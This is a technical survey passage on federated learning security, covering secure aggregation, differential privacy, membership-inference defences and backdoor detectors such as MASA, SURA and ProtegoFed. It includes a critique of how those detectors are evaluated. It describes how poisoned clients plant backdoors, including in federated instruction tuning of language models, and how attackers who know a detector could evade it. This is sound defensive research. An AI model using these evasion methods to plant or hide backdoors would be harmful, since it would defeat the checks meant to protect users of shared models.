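In the usual design for secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 1, 2 and 10 for one parameter. After applying the random numbers, they might send 4, 0 and 9. From these, the server can recover only the total of the original updates, 13.

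This stops a curious server from inverting any single client's update, but it also hides the client that sent 10, because honest clients sending 4, 4 and 5 would produce the same total. The server also cannot compute a median, run Krum or clip long updates. An operator who wants to use any detector or robust rule that needs individual updates must therefore give up this protection or replace it with something more complicated.

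Secure aggregation does not fully protect the data either. If ten clients each send the gradient for a batch of ten examples, the average is exactly the gradient for the combined batch of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack worked on batches of that size, so it could still recover the examples on a network like theirs. The server would not know which client each example came from. Bai and colleagues note that cryptography does not prevent membership inference from the shared model, because clients receive the model unencrypted.

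### Checking updates that the server cannot see

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that its hidden update is no longer than a limit M. If the server accepts only updates with valid proofs and weights them equally, and f of the n clients are malicious, those clients can contribute at most fM/n to the length of the average. Each client must compute a proof that covers all d parameters, and the server must verify n proofs per round. The limit must also be fixed in advance, unless the clients use further cryptography to find the median length. Like clipping, the proof does not limit the update's direction.

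The server can also run a detector on encrypted updates and learn only the scores or flags. It can use encryption that allows arithmetic on the hidden values, or clients can split each update into random shares held by two servers that do not collude. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 clients and 2.7 million parameters, Krum needs 4,950 distances, or about 13 billion multiplications per round, and each multiplication is far slower on hidden values than on ordinary numbers. Finding medians is harder still, because it requires comparisons between hidden values. Encryption also does not correct the detector's mistakes, and the scores themselves can reveal something about the updates.

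A compromise with lower overhead is to reveal the totals of small groups. If nine clients form a three-by-three grid and the server sees the total for each row and column, a single malicious client makes the totals for its row and column look unusual, which identifies it. But each honest client's update is hidden in totals of only three updates, and two malicious clients in different rows and columns would leave four suspects.

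### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from messages, including a passive observer. The client limits the length of its gradients or update and adds random noise. For membership inference, the guarantee implies

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta,$$

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an adversary who wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members.

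Strong differential privacy guarantees can make detection impossible. Suppose a client limits its update to length 1 and wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for the whole update. FLAME's noise formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 per parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the noise would have a length of about 4,800. Two noisy updates would be almost perpendicular even if the originals were identical, and a malicious update would look the same as an honest one. The noise would also overwhelm training unless the server averaged millions of updates.

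Operators can reduce this drawback by protecting single examples instead of whole datasets, or by having the server add noise after combining the updates. The second option lets a detector examine the updates before the server adds noise, but it protects the data from other clients and not from the server.

Small amounts of noise may offer little protection. Kalikman and colleagues added noise to gradients from Gemma 3 4B and measured how much of the text their attack still recovered:

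| Standard deviation of the noise | Word overlap, one sequence | Word overlap, eight sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.00001 | 97% | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 71% | 19% |

In a separate fine-tuning test, noise barely affected the model's accuracy until the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01. So operators could add about ten times the largest amount of noise in the table and lose little accuracy, but Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack at that level.

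### CoFedMID

Bai and colleagues propose CoFedMID, a defence that protects a group of cooperating clients against membership inference. The group might be several hospitals under one administration or devices belonging to one person. A randomly chosen member coordinates the group without seeing the other members' data or models.

1. In each round, the coordinator assigns every member a subset of the classes, and members train only on examples from those classes. The subsets overlap as little as possible and together cover every class. They shrink during training, from 50 classes to 20 on CIFAR-100, so the model has fewer chances to memorise any one example.
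2. From the tenth round, members bring back some of the excluded examples to recover accuracy. An algorithm learns which examples reduce the loss most, and an extra term in the training objective discourages overconfident predictions on them.
3. Members add noise to the last layers of their models. They choose it so that it cancels out when the server averages the models.

If member k has weight $a_k$ in the average and starts with random noise $\delta'_k$, it adds

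$$\delta_k = \delta'_k - \frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j^2}\sum_j a_j\,\delta'_j,$$

which makes $\sum_k a_k \delta_k$ zero. Two members with equal weights that start with 0.3 and 0.1 would add 0.1 and −0.1.

Bai and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-100 with ten clients. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5. AUC averaged 0.77 without a defence, 0.54 when two clients used CoFedMID and 0.53 when five did. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks identified an average of 7% of members without a defence and 1.6% with CoFedMID, which is still 16 times the rate for guessing.

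The following table compares CoFedMID and DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, as defences against SeqMIA, the strongest of the seven attacks. Without a defence, SeqMIA had an AUC of 0.89 and the model had an accuracy of 46%.

| Clients defended | SeqMIA's AUC, DP-SGD | SeqMIA's AUC, CoFedMID | Accuracy lost, DP-SGD | Accuracy lost, CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1 point | 1 point |
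| 5 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 16 points | 4 points |

DP-SGD did badly here partly because its guarantee was weak. With all ten clients defended, SeqMIA identified 47% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This result is possible only if ε is above 6, assuming a negligible δ. More noise would have given a stronger guarantee but reduced accuracy even further. CoFedMID has no such guarantee, so a better attack could undo its protection.

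An adversary who knows the group's members can average their models, which cancels the noise. When Bai and colleagues tried this against a group of five on CIFAR-100, SeqMIA's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.66. As the formula is written, each member also adds the same number to every parameter it changes. A server that knew this might be able to estimate the number from the average change in those parameters and subtract it, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

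CoFedMID needs labelled classes and honest members, and it increased local training time by about 40% on average. The experiments did not cover reconstruction.

It also conflicts with detectors that inspect updates. On CIFAR-100, members added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to the last 20% of their parameters. In ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, this noise would typically have a length above 100, so members' updates would probably fail any length test. If the server excluded one member or clipped the updates, the noise would no longer cancel. The operator would have to exempt the whole group from these checks, and a malicious client inside it could then send an update of any length.

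## Checking behaviour and training data when updates look normal

An update can resemble the honest ones in every statistic and still carry a backdoor. But the server can add the update to the shared model to get the client's own model, then run that model on inputs of its choice or train it further. ARGUS, for example, searches a neighbour's model for a trigger, and SD-CSFL measures a model's uncertainty on synthetic images. Clients can also inspect their own training examples, which the server never sees.

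Testing a model's behaviour usually requires some clean data, as FLTrust does for its reference, and takes more computation than comparing updates. The server must also see each client's update separately, so these tests don't work under ordinary secure aggregation. They try to find the client responsible for an attack before its update enters the combined model, whereas clipped fine-tuning repairs that model afterwards.

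### Making each model unlearn its task

*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) proposes MASA, a behavioural detector from the team that later developed AlignIns. MASA is based on the idea that some parameters of a backdoored model serve mainly the trigger and do little on clean inputs. If the server deliberately trains the model to do worse on clean data, the damage falls mostly on the other parameters, so the model should get worse at its main task faster than an honest one.

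1. The server rebuilds each client's model, mixing in part of the average update $\bar\Delta$:

$$\tilde w_i = w_t + \lambda\,\Delta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\bar\Delta.$$

2. It trains this model on a clean dataset with the sign of the gradient reversed, so that each step raises the loss.
3. It adds up the losses from all the steps.
4. It scores each client by how far its total lies from the median, and drops clients with unusually high totals.
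5. It averages the original updates of the remaining clients.

Step 1 mixes the models to account for heterogeneous data. An honest client with only a few classes produces a model that does badly on the others, so its losses would look unusual without mixing. Mixing gives every model some of what the other clients learned. It also multiplies the difference between any two clients' models by λ, whether the clients are honest or malicious, so it can help only by changing how the models respond to unlearning.

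In a system with two malicious clients out of six, the malicious models had much higher losses during unlearning than the honest ones, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove the explanation, because a malicious client that relabels part of its data also trains on fewer correct examples, and that alone might make its model easier to damage.

The clean data must overlap with the clients' data; otherwise the server makes the models unlearn an unrelated task. Xu and colleagues suggest producing the clean data with an image generator.

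### Unlearning with ten images

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested MASA with different amounts of clean data, using very heterogeneous CIFAR-100 data (α = 0.1) and four malicious clients out of 20. Across six attacks, the attack success rate averaged 0.35% when the server had 500 clean images and 80% when it had ten. With FLTrust, the rate was 93% even with 500 images. The paper's own detector, SURA, reduced it to 0.53% with only ten images, which can cover at most ten of the 100 classes.

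SURA reuses the same ten images for many unlearning steps, which causes a problem with batch normalisation. In inference mode, a normalisation layer uses running averages of the mean and variance collected during training, and unlearning changes these too. If each step replaces a tenth of the old average, a common setting, only 28% of the original remains after 12 steps, and the rest comes from ten images processed by a damaged model.

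A high loss at the end can therefore come from the changed parameters, the drifted averages or the combination of the two. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at the start and 9.0 at the end. With the new parameters and the old averages it is 4.0, and with the old parameters and the new averages it is 2.5. Of the total rise of 8.0, the parameters account for 3.0, the drift for 1.5 and their interaction for the remaining 3.5. SURA keeps only the 3.0:

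1. The server builds the mixed model with λ = 0.9 and gives it the shared model's running averages.
2. It measures the loss on the ten labelled images.
3. It takes 12 unlearning steps on the same images.
4. It restores the shared model's running averages, measures the loss again and records the increase.
5. It standardises the increases with the median and MAD, and drops clients above 2.03. It sets this threshold beforehand, from training runs without attackers.

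With the false positive rate held equal, the choice of measurement made a large difference:

| Measurement after 12 steps | Malicious clients caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses over all steps | 42% | 82% |
| Final loss | 84% | 29% |
| Final loss with the shared averages restored | 94% | 0.8% |

In the main tests, SURA caught 95.2% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 1.65% of benign ones. With four malicious clients in every round, about one malicious update got through every five rounds, which was apparently too rare to sustain a backdoor. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of plain averaging. Rounds took 16% longer than with plain averaging, while MASA with 500 images made them 48% longer.

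The settings did not carry over well to another task. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, attack success averaged 26% under SURA and 49% under MASA with 500 images. Kim and colleagues did not recalibrate the threshold for this test, so it's unclear how much a new threshold would help. Recalibrating would require more training runs that the operator knows are free of attackers.

They also tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers succeeded less than 0.4% of the time without the server's ten images, but 95% of the time when they had the exact images and adjusted both the direction and the length of their updates. SURA's security therefore depends on keeping the ten images secret throughout training. Three other random sets of ten worked about as well with the same threshold, so the server could perhaps change the images regularly, although nobody has tested this. SURA is also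 designed for networks with batch normalisation, which most language models do not use.

### Comparing how models group their inputs

Another approach is to check whether inputs that produce similar outputs in one client's model also do so in the others. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique for comparing the internal representations of neural networks and applies it to the models' output vectors.

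1. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean test items per class.
2. For every pair of items, it computes the cosine distance between the two output vectors. With ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances per client.
3. It compares two clients by correlating their lists of distances. The dissimilarity is one minus the correlation.
4. It computes each client's local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the client's surroundings are with those of its nearest neighbours. The factor is about 1 inside a group and higher outside it. The server flags clients above 1.5.
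5. It removes the flagged clients and repeats step 4 until it finds no more. This can expose attackers who had looked normal because they were close to other attackers.

Suppose the items are a cat, a dog and a truck. In one honest model, the distance is 0.3 from cat to dog, 0.9 from cat to truck and 0.8 from dog to truck. In another, the same distances are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.9. The two lists correlate perfectly, so the dissimilarity is zero even though the models' parameters may be quite different. A model with distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 has a dissimilarity of 0.36 from both.

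In tests on five image and text datasets with ten clients, up to 40% of them malicious, the detector caught every malicious client when data were identically distributed and 99.4% when they were mildly heterogeneous (α = 0.9). The false positive rate was below 2% in both cases. When the detector ran during continuous attacks by 40% of the clients, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%. But the attackers in the image tests trained for twice as many epochs as honest clients, which probably made them easier to find.

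The ten-class tasks required 1,000 clean items, and checking ten clients took 2 to 9 seconds. The server lowers its threshold if the remaining clients are still too far apart compared with the distances among honest clients in the early rounds. Like GShield, the method therefore assumes that nobody attacks at the start.

The server compares models' behaviour only on clean items, so it can miss a backdoor that changes behaviour only on triggered ones. An attacker who knows the method could train an honest model, compute its list of distances and penalise the backdoored model for departing from that list. Zhang and colleagues did not test this attack. They argue that a model that behaves like the honest ones can carry only a negligible backdoor, but this does not follow from a comparison on clean items. The stealthy attacker they tested kept its update close to the honest ones, and the detector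 caught it every time.

### Losses that clients report

A much cheaper check uses a single number per client. In FL-LTD, which Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose, each client reports its average training loss $\ell_i^t$ in every round. The server computes the relative change,

$$\frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

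where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It flags a client if the loss jumps, which may indicate an attack, or if the loss barely moves while it is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds. Each new flag restarts the count, so a client that alternates between honest and malicious rounds does not regain full weight at once.

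The check needs no clean data and almost no computation, but it relies on a reported loss, which a malicious client can make up. If the loss was 0.50 in the last round, the client can report 0.48. A client planting a backdoor could even report its true loss on clean examples, since a good backdoor leaves that loss nearly unchanged.

The only experiment trained on handwritten digits for 20 rounds with five clients, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. The malicious client attacked by falsifying its reported loss. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so false reports alone could not have reduced its accuracy to 41%, and Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain what did. They report no detection rates and did not test a backdoor or an attacker who reports plausible losses.

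FL-LTD is poorly suited to secure aggregation, even though it doesn't inspect updates, because the server cannot reduce the weight of an update it cannot access. The flagged client would have to shrink its own update, and a malicious client could skip this step.

### Auditing neighbours with artificial inputs

Clients that train without a server can test their neighbours' models directly. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) assigns this job to a few clients, called defence nodes, which run three tests on the models they receive.

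- **Nonsense inputs.** The auditor feeds the model inputs such as random noise or a sentence made of one repeated word. An honest model should spread its probability over many classes, while a backdoored one may favour the attacker's target. The score is the highest value, over all such inputs, of $p_{\max}(1 - H/\ln C)$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest class probability, H is the entropy and C is the number of classes. With five classes, an even spread scores 0. A probability of 0.9 for one class and 0.025 for each of the others scores 0.64.
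- **Noise inside the model.** The auditor adds random noise to the internal representation of an ordinary input and measures how much the prediction changes. This test targets attackers who train their models to give uncertain answers to nonsense. Pan and Tang expect such a model to have unusually abrupt boundaries between classes.
- **Uneven activations.** On 16 clean inputs, the auditor checks whether a few neurons respond far more strongly than the rest.

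The auditor measures how far each of a neighbour's three results is from the median of the audited neighbours, in units of the MAD. If these distances are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the neighbour's reward for the round is $e^{-(z_1+z_2+z_3)}$, and its trust score is a running average of its rewards. Auditors average only models from neighbours with a trust score above 0.4. The other clients give 50% of the weight to their own models, 45% to neighbouring auditors and 5% to the remaining neighbours.

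The reward is very strict. By the definition of the MAD, at least half of the audited neighbours are one MAD or more from the median on any test, so their reward is at most $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ even if all of them are honest. Over a long run, this could exclude many honest neighbours. The experiments lasted only 15 rounds, and Pan and Tang do not report false positive rates.

They tested 20 clients, four of them auditors, on sentences from medical abstracts and pictures of traffic signs. With 30% malicious clients, the attack success rates were:

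| Defence | Text, network with hubs | Text, equal numbers of neighbours | Signs, network with hubs | Signs, equal numbers of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59% | 75% | 60% | 73% |
| FLAME | 12% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Auditors at random positions | 29% | 27% | 13% | 11% |
| Auditors at chosen positions | 10% | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The chosen positions put an auditor next to as many clients as possible, and favoured hubs where the network had them. FLAME did better in one of the four settings, but its accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower than with auditors at the chosen positions. The experiments also kept malicious clients to less than half of any auditor's neighbours.

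The attackers in these tests disguised the length and direction of their updates but did not disguise their responses to the audit. Pan and Tang argue that evading the audit is practically impossible because the inputs are private. But in the traffic sign test, two of the three nonsense inputs were fixed patterns, a checkerboard and a uniform shift of the colour channels, which anyone who has read the paper can reproduce. Auditing needs little clean data and sacrifices little privacy, since the neighbours already exchange models and the tests only run them, without any training. Pan and Tang acknowledge that very heterogeneous data can make honest models indistinguishable from malicious ones.

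### Poisoned examples held by honest clients

All these detectors look for a client that differs from the others, so they fail if an attacker plants poisoned examples in every client's data. This could happen in federated instruction tuning, where several organisations jointly fine-tune a language model on pairs of instructions and answers. They may collect these pairs from users' conversations or outside suppliers, so an attacker can poison many honest clients' data without controlling any of the clients.

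In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 25 honest clients, each with 10% poisoned examples. The trigger made the model add an invitation to click on a malicious link. When the trigger was rare words and the questions came from the WebQA dataset, the attack succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 97% under both Krum and the median. Every update contained the backdoor, so even the exact average of the honest clients' updates was a poisoned reference. SURA would face the same problem, because it compares each client with the median of the round. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly, the backdoor began to appear once about 2% of examples were poisoned.

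Each client therefore has to search its own data for poisoned examples, which works badly because a client may have only a few hundred examples in total. In one test, ten clients separately ran GraCeFul, a filter designed for centralized training, and it found 49% of the poisoned examples.

### Filtering examples with ProtegoFed

ProtegoFed runs once, before training starts, and lets clients combine what they learn about clean data without sharing examples. The clients fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to the frozen weights.

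1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every training example, using only the B matrix in the model's last layer. In a model with seven billion parameters, this matrix has 16,384.
2. It converts the gradients into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform and reduces them to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. It clusters the examples with two different algorithms and keeps the result with the better-separated clusters. If neither separates them well, it treats all its data as clean.
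4. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, computed before the reduction to two dimensions.
5. The server clusters these centres and averages those in the largest group.
6. Each client adds this global centre to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

The method relies on a backdoor linking many different inputs to one output. Zhao and colleagues argue that networks learn such a simple link at low frequencies, which makes the poisoned examples stand out after the transform. But the transform in the paper preserves every distance and angle between gradients, so the useful signal must already be in the gradients, and clustering should find much the same groups without the transform.

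The global centre protects clients whose data are mostly poisoned, since their largest local cluster is the poisoned one. In one test, 40% of clients had 10% poisoned data. Two other groups, each with 30% of the clients, had 70% poisoned data, with a different attacker for each group. Local clustering alone found 11% of the poisoned examples, and correcting it with the global centre raised this to 99%. The correction worked because the clients with mostly clean data were the largest of the three groups. If the other two groups had held the same attacker's examples, their centres would probably have formed the largest cluster, and the clients would have kept the poisoned examples.

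In the main tests, which combined four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero every time. It also did so on nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On clean data, it reduced accuracy by less than one point.

The filter sometimes discards many clean examples. On the smallest model, it caught 94.8% of the poisoned examples, but only about 53% of the examples it removed were poisoned, so it threw away roughly 9% of the clean data. Zhao and colleagues do not say which clean examples it removed. If they were mostly unusual ones, the filter would discard rare data within each client, much as update detectors penalize clients with rare data.

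The filter needs no clean dataset. It took about 13 seconds, around 1% of the training time, and training then ran faster because there were fewer examples. Each client reveals only the centre of a cluster. The server can reverse the transform to recover the average gradient of perhaps 180 examples for one small matrix, but clients already send this kind of information during training. The later updates can still go through secure aggregation because the server doesn't need to inspect them.

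The test against an attacker who knew the method is inconclusive. This attacker linked one trigger to four different outputs to make the poisoned examples look less uniform, and recall fell to 62%. However, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. An attacker who used fewer outputs, such as two, might both hide the examples and produce a working backdoor.

A malicious client can also skip ProtegoFed's filter. When 40% of clients did this and sent the server false centres, the honest clients still found over 99% of their own poisoned examples. Keeping the malicious clients' updates out of the model required a second defence, FreqFed, which clusters the updates themselves. FreqFed alone had failed when poisoned examples were spread among honest clients.

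## Testing a detector against realistic backdoors

A detector's results can depend heavily on the test data. *Decoding FL Defenses* tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its past ones, on three image datasets. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, FLDetector caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters divided by writer, it missed every attacker because it flagged no clients at all. Honest updates differed more from one another on FEMNIST, which made malicious updates harder to distinguish.

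Many published tests use the easier conditions. *Decoding FL Defenses* reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 30% used only the handwritten digits, half used identically distributed data, and 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. Only 24% simulated a system with very many devices.

### Triggers to include

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square in the corner of an image. A test should vary the pattern's appearance, because *Color Matters* (2026) found that the trigger's colour affects how often the attack works.

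A trigger can also be a rare natural input, like the photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues labelled as trucks. Everyday objects can be triggers too. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses, and they warn that testing defences only with artificial patches can make them look stronger than they are.

Attackers can also optimise the trigger against the shared model, which every client receives. They can search for a pattern that the model already tends to associate with the target class, so they don't have to train it to respond to an arbitrary one. A3FL optimises a small patch in this way, and IBA trains a second network that generates the change to each image.

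Several malicious clients can split a trigger, each training on one piece of it. The best-known example is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA).

### Six detectors in the same test

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on all four kinds of trigger under the same conditions. It divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with heterogeneous data (α = 0.5), ten of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round, and any malicious client it picked poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples.

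The attack began after 2,000 rounds of normal training and 300 more with the defence running. It lasted 300 rounds, and training continued for 300 rounds after it ended. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. The table gives the detectors' results for a fixed trigger and for IBA, with attack success averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Detector | Precision, fixed trigger | Recall, fixed trigger | Attack success, fixed trigger | Recall, IBA | Attack success, IBA |
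|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 58.2% | | 100% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 1.2% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 35.2% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 81.8% | 100% |

FLAME, which drops clients outside the main cluster of models, did worse than chance. Dao and colleagues measured precision and recall only in rounds with at least one attacker, where an average of about 15% of the sampled clients were malicious. FLAME's precision was 4.1% and its recall was 11.5%, so it flagged roughly four of the ten clients in each of these rounds. Flagging four at random would have given a precision of 15% and a recall of about 40%.

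FLAME dropped mostly honest clients, so the malicious share of the remaining updates rose from about 15% to 23%. That increase explains how FLAME could make the backdoor stronger than it was with no defence.

BackdoorIndicator adds an artificial task to the shared model and evaluates each client's model on that task. Against IBA, its recall was 99.3% but its precision was only 13.5%, about what a detector would get by flagging every client. On FEMNIST, it flagged 99% of clients in rounds with no attacker.

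FLDetector's precision and recall did not change across the five attacks that Dao and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. These figures would fit a detector that removed the same five clients every time, two of them malicious. When clients are sampled at random, FLDetector also lacks the continuous history it needs for each client.

Multi-Krum did best, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, so it could not raise a false alarm in a round without attackers. If a real server always removed two of the ten clients, at least half of its flags would be false, since the average round contains only one attacker.

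The ranking changed completely on FEMNIST, where the server sampled 30 of 3,550 clients per round. Multi-Krum's recall against the fixed trigger fell from 83% to 26%, even though the server still gave it the number of attackers. It caught only 2% of malicious updates when the trigger was a rare input and 0.2% with IBA. DeepSight, which inspects models and clusters them, had 94% recall on FEMNIST, up from 10% on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 58%. It also flagged 26% of clients in rounds without attackers, and FLAME flagged 39%.

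### Why catching 82% of malicious updates was not enough

On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 82% to 85% of malicious updates whichever trigger was used, but attack success ranged from 3.4% for the split trigger to 100% for IBA. Recall alone therefore did not determine whether the backdoor worked.

The attackers sent about 300 updates during the attack. When they used IBA, Multi-Krum accepted about 55 of them, or one every five or six rounds. SURA, the unlearning detector, accepted malicious updates at about the same rate, but they did not sustain a backdoor.

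IBA depends less on poisoned updates because its trigger exploits what the model has already learned. Dao and colleagues found that the trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before any client had poisoned the model. At that stage, images with the trigger were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

A detector that inspects updates cannot stop an optimised trigger from working on a clean model, because there is no malicious update to find. Even a detector that caught every attacker could have left the trigger's success rate at up to 60%. Reducing it further requires a model that resists such triggers. A test of an optimised trigger should therefore measure its success rate on a clean model first, and judge the detector only on the increase that poisoning causes.

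### Krum under repeated and single attacks

Dao and colleagues also tested the fixed trigger in an attack where malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled up their updates to replace the shared model. This reversed the results of three robust rules on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Attack success, repeated attack | Attack success, single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
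| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped the single attack because a scaled update is easy to trim or clip. Neither stopped the repeated attack, whose updates were ordinary in size. Dao and colleagues say Krum failed because the scaled updates, though far from the honest ones, were close to each other and so got good scores.

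This explanation is doubtful. With ten clients and f = 3, the highest value that Krum's theory allows, Krum compares each update with its five nearest neighbours. A scaled update would therefore have five close neighbours only if at least six clients were malicious. With that many attackers, the trimmed mean should have failed too. On FEMNIST, Krum held the single attack to 0.6%. The result still shows that an operator who tested Krum only against repeated attacks could be badly wrong about its safety.

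### Errors in test code

Some published attacks look stronger or weaker than they are because of programming errors. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after normalising the image, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter the model, but a real attacker can only change the image before this step. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the code normalises it by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25. White then becomes 2, the highest value a real image can have. A trigger with a normalised value of 3 would need a brightness of 1.25, which no image file or camera can produce.

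A3FL's published code had a related error that let poisoned pixel values range from −2 to 2, when only values between 0 and 1 were valid. The attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so the results could not show whether it worked on new inputs. 3DFed's code contained a faulty version of DeepSight that was worse at detecting malicious updates, so the attack looked better at evading DeepSight than it was.

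An operator can catch many of these errors by saving some triggered inputs as ordinary files, reloading them and checking that the attack still works. The triggered test images should also be made from images that no attacker used in training.

### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

Many papers test defences against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits a trigger among several malicious clients. Its inventors reported that it was stronger and harder to detect than a single attacker using the full trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that this comparison changes the number of malicious clients as well as the trigger. DBA uses four clients instead of one, so it also sends more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared split and full triggers with the same number of attackers.

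They made this comparison in 875 paired runs, 20 of which did not finish. In most of them, 100 clients held heterogeneous data (α = 0.5), and the server sampled ten per round. Each comparison used the same clients, data and sampling order, and changed only the attack:

- one attacker with the full trigger
- four attackers, each with the full trigger
- four attackers, each with a different quarter of the trigger.

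Adding attackers raised attack success in every run of all 30 comparisons, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest increases were in tests with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by only −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit attacks had the same tuning.

Lian and colleagues also recreated the original DBA setting, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 more rounds of honest training, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update. Four attackers using the full trigger were 22.8 points above that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four. Most of DBA's advantage therefore came from sending four malicious updates.

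Splitting the trigger helped the attack when the pieces were far apart. DBA normally places them close together, and the split trigger's success on CIFAR-10 was then 9.6 points lower than the full trigger's after 100 honest rounds. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, it was 16.6 points higher. Testing a defence only against the usual layout therefore tests it against a weak version of the attack.

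A single piece of a split trigger often activated the backdoor on its own. In models trained on a split trigger, the best piece typically had 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models, one piece alone worked on at least 80% of inputs. A test that uses only the full trigger could miss a backdoor that still responds to one piece.

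Lian and colleagues tested repair with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. In their tests, no single piece of the trigger still worked in a model where the full trigger had stopped working. But the repair often failed to remove the full trigger. With the pieces in the corners, the split backdoor still succeeded on 58% of inputs after the repair, compared with 35% for the full-trigger backdoor. They also checked 15 papers that had used DBA in their experiments, and none had tested single pieces.

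### Conflicting results for FLAME

Lian and colleagues also tested FLAME, which rejected 78% of malicious updates with the full trigger. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, it rejected only 11.5% with a fixed trigger. Both teams trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and α = 0.5.

Differences in the attack may explain part of this gap. In the tests where FLAME did well, malicious clients trained for six epochs and honest ones for two, which would make the malicious updates easier to spot. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because on handwritten digits both groups trained for two epochs and FLAME still rejected 80% of malicious updates.

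The code may also affect detection results. Lian and colleagues found that the first version of their code passed batch normalisation's running averages through the defences along with the ordinary parameters. This invalidated all their CIFAR-10 tests with defences, and they had to rerun them. Running averages can be much larger than parameter changes, so they can dominate a comparison of whole models. An operator should check how the code treats them before trusting any published detection rate.

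### Persistence after the attack stops

A backdoor persists if it still works after the attackers have left and only honest clients are training. A high attack success rate while malicious updates are still arriving does not show persistence, but 12 of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed did not test the backdoor after those updates stopped. Persistence matters for detection because the server may accept malicious updates for a few rounds before it catches the attackers.

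Dao and colleagues counted how many rounds after an attack its success rate stayed above 50%. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger lasted for 263 rounds, while A3FL and IBA lasted until the test ended at round 300. On FEMNIST, the fixed trigger lasted for 48 rounds and a rare-input trigger for 198.

These counts can be misleading. The split trigger lasted zero rounds on CIFAR-10 only because its success rate never reached 50%. IBA's trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before the attack, so its success rate might have stayed above 50% with no poisoning at all. A graph of the success rate over time, with the clean model's rate marked, avoids both problems.

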